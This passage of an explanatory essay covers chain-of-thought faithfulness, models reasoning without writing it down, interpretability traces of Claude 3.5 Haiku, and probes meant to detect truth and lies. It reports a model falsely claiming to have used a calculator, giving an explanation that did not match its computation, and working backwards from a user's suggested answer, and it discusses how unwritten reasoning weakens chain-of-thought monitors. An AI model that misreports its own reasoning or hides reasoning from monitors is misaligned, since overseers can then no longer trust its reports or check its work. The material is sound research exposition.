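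Models trained to reason at length seem to write more faithful reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than similar models without such training, although the study used only one type of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Arcuschin and colleagues compared answers to reversed questions and also found reasoning models more faithful, though not entirely faithful.

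Parcalabescu and Frank objected in 2024 that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. A hint test also detects only the influences that researchers thought to insert. If a model tends to average any column of digits, that tendency affects its answer without any hint in the prompt, so researchers have nothing to remove.

### Reasoning that needs no writing

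Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which each token passes through a fixed number of layers. The model can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Consistent with this argument, tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, and that monitors that read them did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions.

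Many category errors take hardly any reasoning. Treating region codes as quantities, for example, is a single step, or perhaps just an assumption, so a model can make the error without writing anything about it. Even a chain of thought that covers the calculation at length might never mention what the codes stand for.

Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning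 to base models that predict text more accurately and to some changes in architecture.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Interpretability researchers study the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million "features" to imitate groups of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something people can name, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers can trace which features strengthen which others as the model produces its answer.

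When they gave the model 36 + 59, they found two calculations running in parallel:

- **A rough sum.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 strengthen a feature for a sum near 92.
- **An exact last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 strengthen a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers found. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method for adding developed because that method produced correct predictions.

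A trace through the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real one, so the Anthropic team tested it by changing activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The rough calculation still supplied the 9 in the tens place, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, so the explanation is incomplete.

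In another test, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of scientific references. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the first volume. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too, although the list didn't mention addition. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs the addition they attributed to it.

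### Why a false explanation of a right answer matters

The model's answer and the arithmetic in its explanation were both correct, but its claim that this arithmetic produced the answer was false. "How did you get that?" is a question about cause, and the model answered with a justification, which is a category error in the loose sense. The error does not matter to someone who only wants to confirm that 36 + 59 is 95.

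A mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation matters more when someone uses the explanation to decide which other sums the model can do. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a shortcut may not. Models write a number from left to right, so they have to predict a carry before they have written the digits it comes from. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied models that predict carries with a shortcut, looking only one digit ahead.

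In 147 + 255, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so that column carries only if the units column does. The units column carries because 7 + 5 = 12, so the answer is 402. A model that uses the tens digits but not the units digits can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

With two numbers, this doubt arises only when the digits in the next column add up to 9, which is true of 10% of digit pairs. With three numbers, the units column can carry up to 2, so the carry is in doubt when the next column adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which is true of 20% of the possible sets of three digits. Baeumel and colleagues found that the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more. A user who believed that a model of this type carries the one would not expect that failure.

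Other models besides Claude 3.5 Haiku also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating this helix, much as a clock hand moves. On a dial with ten marks, a hand that starts at 6 and advances 9 places stops at 5. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also uses circular representations, and introduces it with the problem of finding which month is six months after August.

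### An answer worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also examined chain-of-thought reasoning, which the model writes before its answer, unlike its explanation of 36 + 59. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The trace showed only a guess, with no sign of a real calculation, although the researchers caution that their method could have missed something.

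In another version, the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and gotten 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. According to the trace, the model had worked backward from the user's answer to the cosine it would require. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the chain of thought arrived at that answer instead. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model correctly got 8 whatever the user suggested.

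The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 looks believable. The model presented the value the cosine would need to have as its actual value, which is a category error in the loose sense. A reader with a calculator could find the wrong value, but couldn't tell from the text that the model had reasoned backwards. The intervention goes further than an ordinary hint test because it shows how the hint entered the calculation.

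Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model is doing. The method didn't show why the model used the user's answer at all. The researchers also had a clear guess of what they would find in these examples. Someone who traced the calculation of the mean region without such a guess might see features for addition and division working normally. To catch the error, they would have to notice that nothing in the trace marked the region column as labels.

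### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model's output from its internal activity. Researchers don't need to understand the computation to train one. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The small model Gemma 2 2B, for instance, uses 2,304 numbers. Researchers record these lists for many answers that they have labelled right or wrong, and then train the probe to predict the labels. The simplest type, a linear probe, calculates

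score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*,

where the *h*s are the model's numbers and training sets the *w*s and *b*. A high score means that the answer is probably right.

The probe may learn something that only correlates with correctness. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, for example, a probe can score well by detecting length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed their training data to prevent this. They added "True" or "False" to each of the models' own answers to trivia questions, and the probe had to predict whether the added word was accurate. Both right and wrong answers received each word equally often, so the probe could not succeed by using only an answer's length or style, or only the added word.

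They trained the probes on the TriviaQA question set and tested them, without further training, on two other sets. The table shows how often a probe scored an accurate label higher than an inaccurate one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | New TriviaQA questions | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 74% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 73% | 68% | 57% |

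The probes had learned something that applied beyond their training questions, but these scores are too low to rely on for a single answer. Conventional probes, which Bhandari and colleagues trained on right and wrong answers without the added word, did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models but worse in five of six comparisons on the unfamiliar question sets. A good score on familiar questions can therefore come partly from shortcuts.

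### Probes on new subjects

Results for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, are more encouraging. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked well on the others. Probes trained on every type of data in the study, including several forms of dishonesty, scored high on all of them.

Probes trained on dishonesty transferred much worse to ordinary truth. A probe trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on the five types of truth. A probe trained on another form of lying scored about 28% on them, so it usually got true and false backwards. Testing each probe only on the kind of data it was trained on would not have revealed these failures.

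Adding the word "not" to a statement can reverse a probe's output. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tested probes trained on plain statements, which they classified almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes labelled negated statements almost exactly backwards, and the problem disappeared only in the middle layers. This may be because early layers register which words belong together. A probe would then label "Paris is not in France" as true because "Paris" and "France" go together.

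A perfect score can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lies. A lie detector, like an audit for hidden objectives, would also miss a concept that the model had learned wrongly.

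### Does the model represent the right answer?

Probes would be most useful if models often represented the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. Burns and colleagues reported evidence of this in the early 2020s. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made the same argument with a simple method in *Correctness Is a Direction*. Using fifty questions, they calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers. They then scored answers to new questions by how far the hidden states pointed in the direction of that difference.

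On a set of science questions, this method chose the right answer 66.5% of the time with Gemma 2 2B. Choosing the answer whose wording had the highest probability under the model was right 44.4% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the method scored between 72% and 81% across the models, compared with 29% to 40% for the most probable wording.

The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the probability a model assigns to an answer depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is true. A model might choose better if it were asked directly to pick an option. Armstrong and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that they no longer accept its original conclusion.

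*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states add little to what researchers can learn by simpler methods. The models answered questions in three categories correctly 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of the time. If the categories were equally large, guessing "right" for every answer in the first category and "wrong" for every answer in the other two would be correct about 70% of the time. Adding the hidden state improved on the best prediction from category alone by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the range of chance.

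The paper gives a reason to expect this. A model decides whether to refuse a question, so its hidden state has to contain that decision. But correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and the model does not have to represent it. A probe can find at most the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct, so looking inside the model for correctness itself would, taken literally, be a category error.

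*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested whether errors could be predicted better from models' outputs and hidden states together than from outputs alone. On a multiple-choice task, adding hidden states raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one by 3 to 6 percentage points. On a task about whether certain identifiers existed in a database, the gain was less than half a point, but for one of the models the identifier alone already predicted errors very well, which left little room for improvement.

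*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates question difficulty from answer correctness more directly. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once the researcher accounted for difficulty. But they could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the result. Models therefore seem to carry some information about their own mistakes, but much less than the highest probe scores suggest.

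### Labels that contain the error

All of these probes except the one from Burns and colleagues depend on labels, and a probe trained on human labels inherits the labellers' mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 statements, 50 of which repeat the misreading of p-values in different words. The labellers share the misreading, so they mark all 50 as true, but they label the rest correctly. A probe that tracked the truth would match 950 labels, whereas a probe that tracked what educated people believe would match all 1,000. Training favours the second probe, for the same reason that it can favour a human simulator over a direct translator in the vault example.

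Random labelling mistakes affect a probe less. If the labellers had carelessly mislabelled 50 unrelated statements, no simple pattern would fit those labels, and the probe would probably not learn them. A probe is therefore most likely to learn the errors that people make consistently.

Automatic labels can also be consistently wrong. Bhandari and colleagues labelled answers by comparing their wording with a reference answer. The questions in PopQA are about obscure people and things with ambiguous names, so the models often replied with a question about which one the user meant. The comparison marked these sensible replies as wrong, so a probe that classified them as reasonable would have received a lower score.

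One way around the problem is to train the probe only on statements nobody doubts, such as simple sums and the names of capitals, and hope that it transfers to harder subjects. If such a probe flagged the misread p-value, people who shared the misreading would count it as a false alarm, but the flag would at least give someone a reason to check a statistics textbook. A probe can detect an error that most people share if its labellers don't share it. TruthfulQA offers some hope here, since its labels come from people who knew that the popular answers were wrong.

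Burns and colleagues used no labels. Their method pairs each statement with its negation and searches the model's activity for a pattern that gives the two opposite values, since one must be true and the other false. But other properties also reverse under negation. If most people believe a statement, most people reject its negation, so the method could find a pattern that tracks popular belief instead of truth.

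The method also assumes that one statement in each pair is true. Some philosophers think "the number two is blue" is neither true nor false. If they are right, the same goes for "the number two is not blue", and it would be wrong to assign the two statements opposite truth values. If Magidor is right that the first statement is false, the method can treat the pair like any other. The dispute could therefore matter to someone designing a probe, even though it makes no difference to someone marking a model's answers.

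Ordinary truth labels can also miss category errors. A labeller who checks "the mean of the region column is 2.4" with a calculator will mark it as true, because the codes do average 2.4. Someone who knows from the list of codes that each number stands for a region might want a third label, such as "makes no sense". Early language models distinguished obvious nonsense like "the house eats the sandwich" in their internal layers, so a probe trained with that label could probably catch similar cases. To train it to catch errors involving region codes or p-values, researchers would need labellers who recognise those errors.
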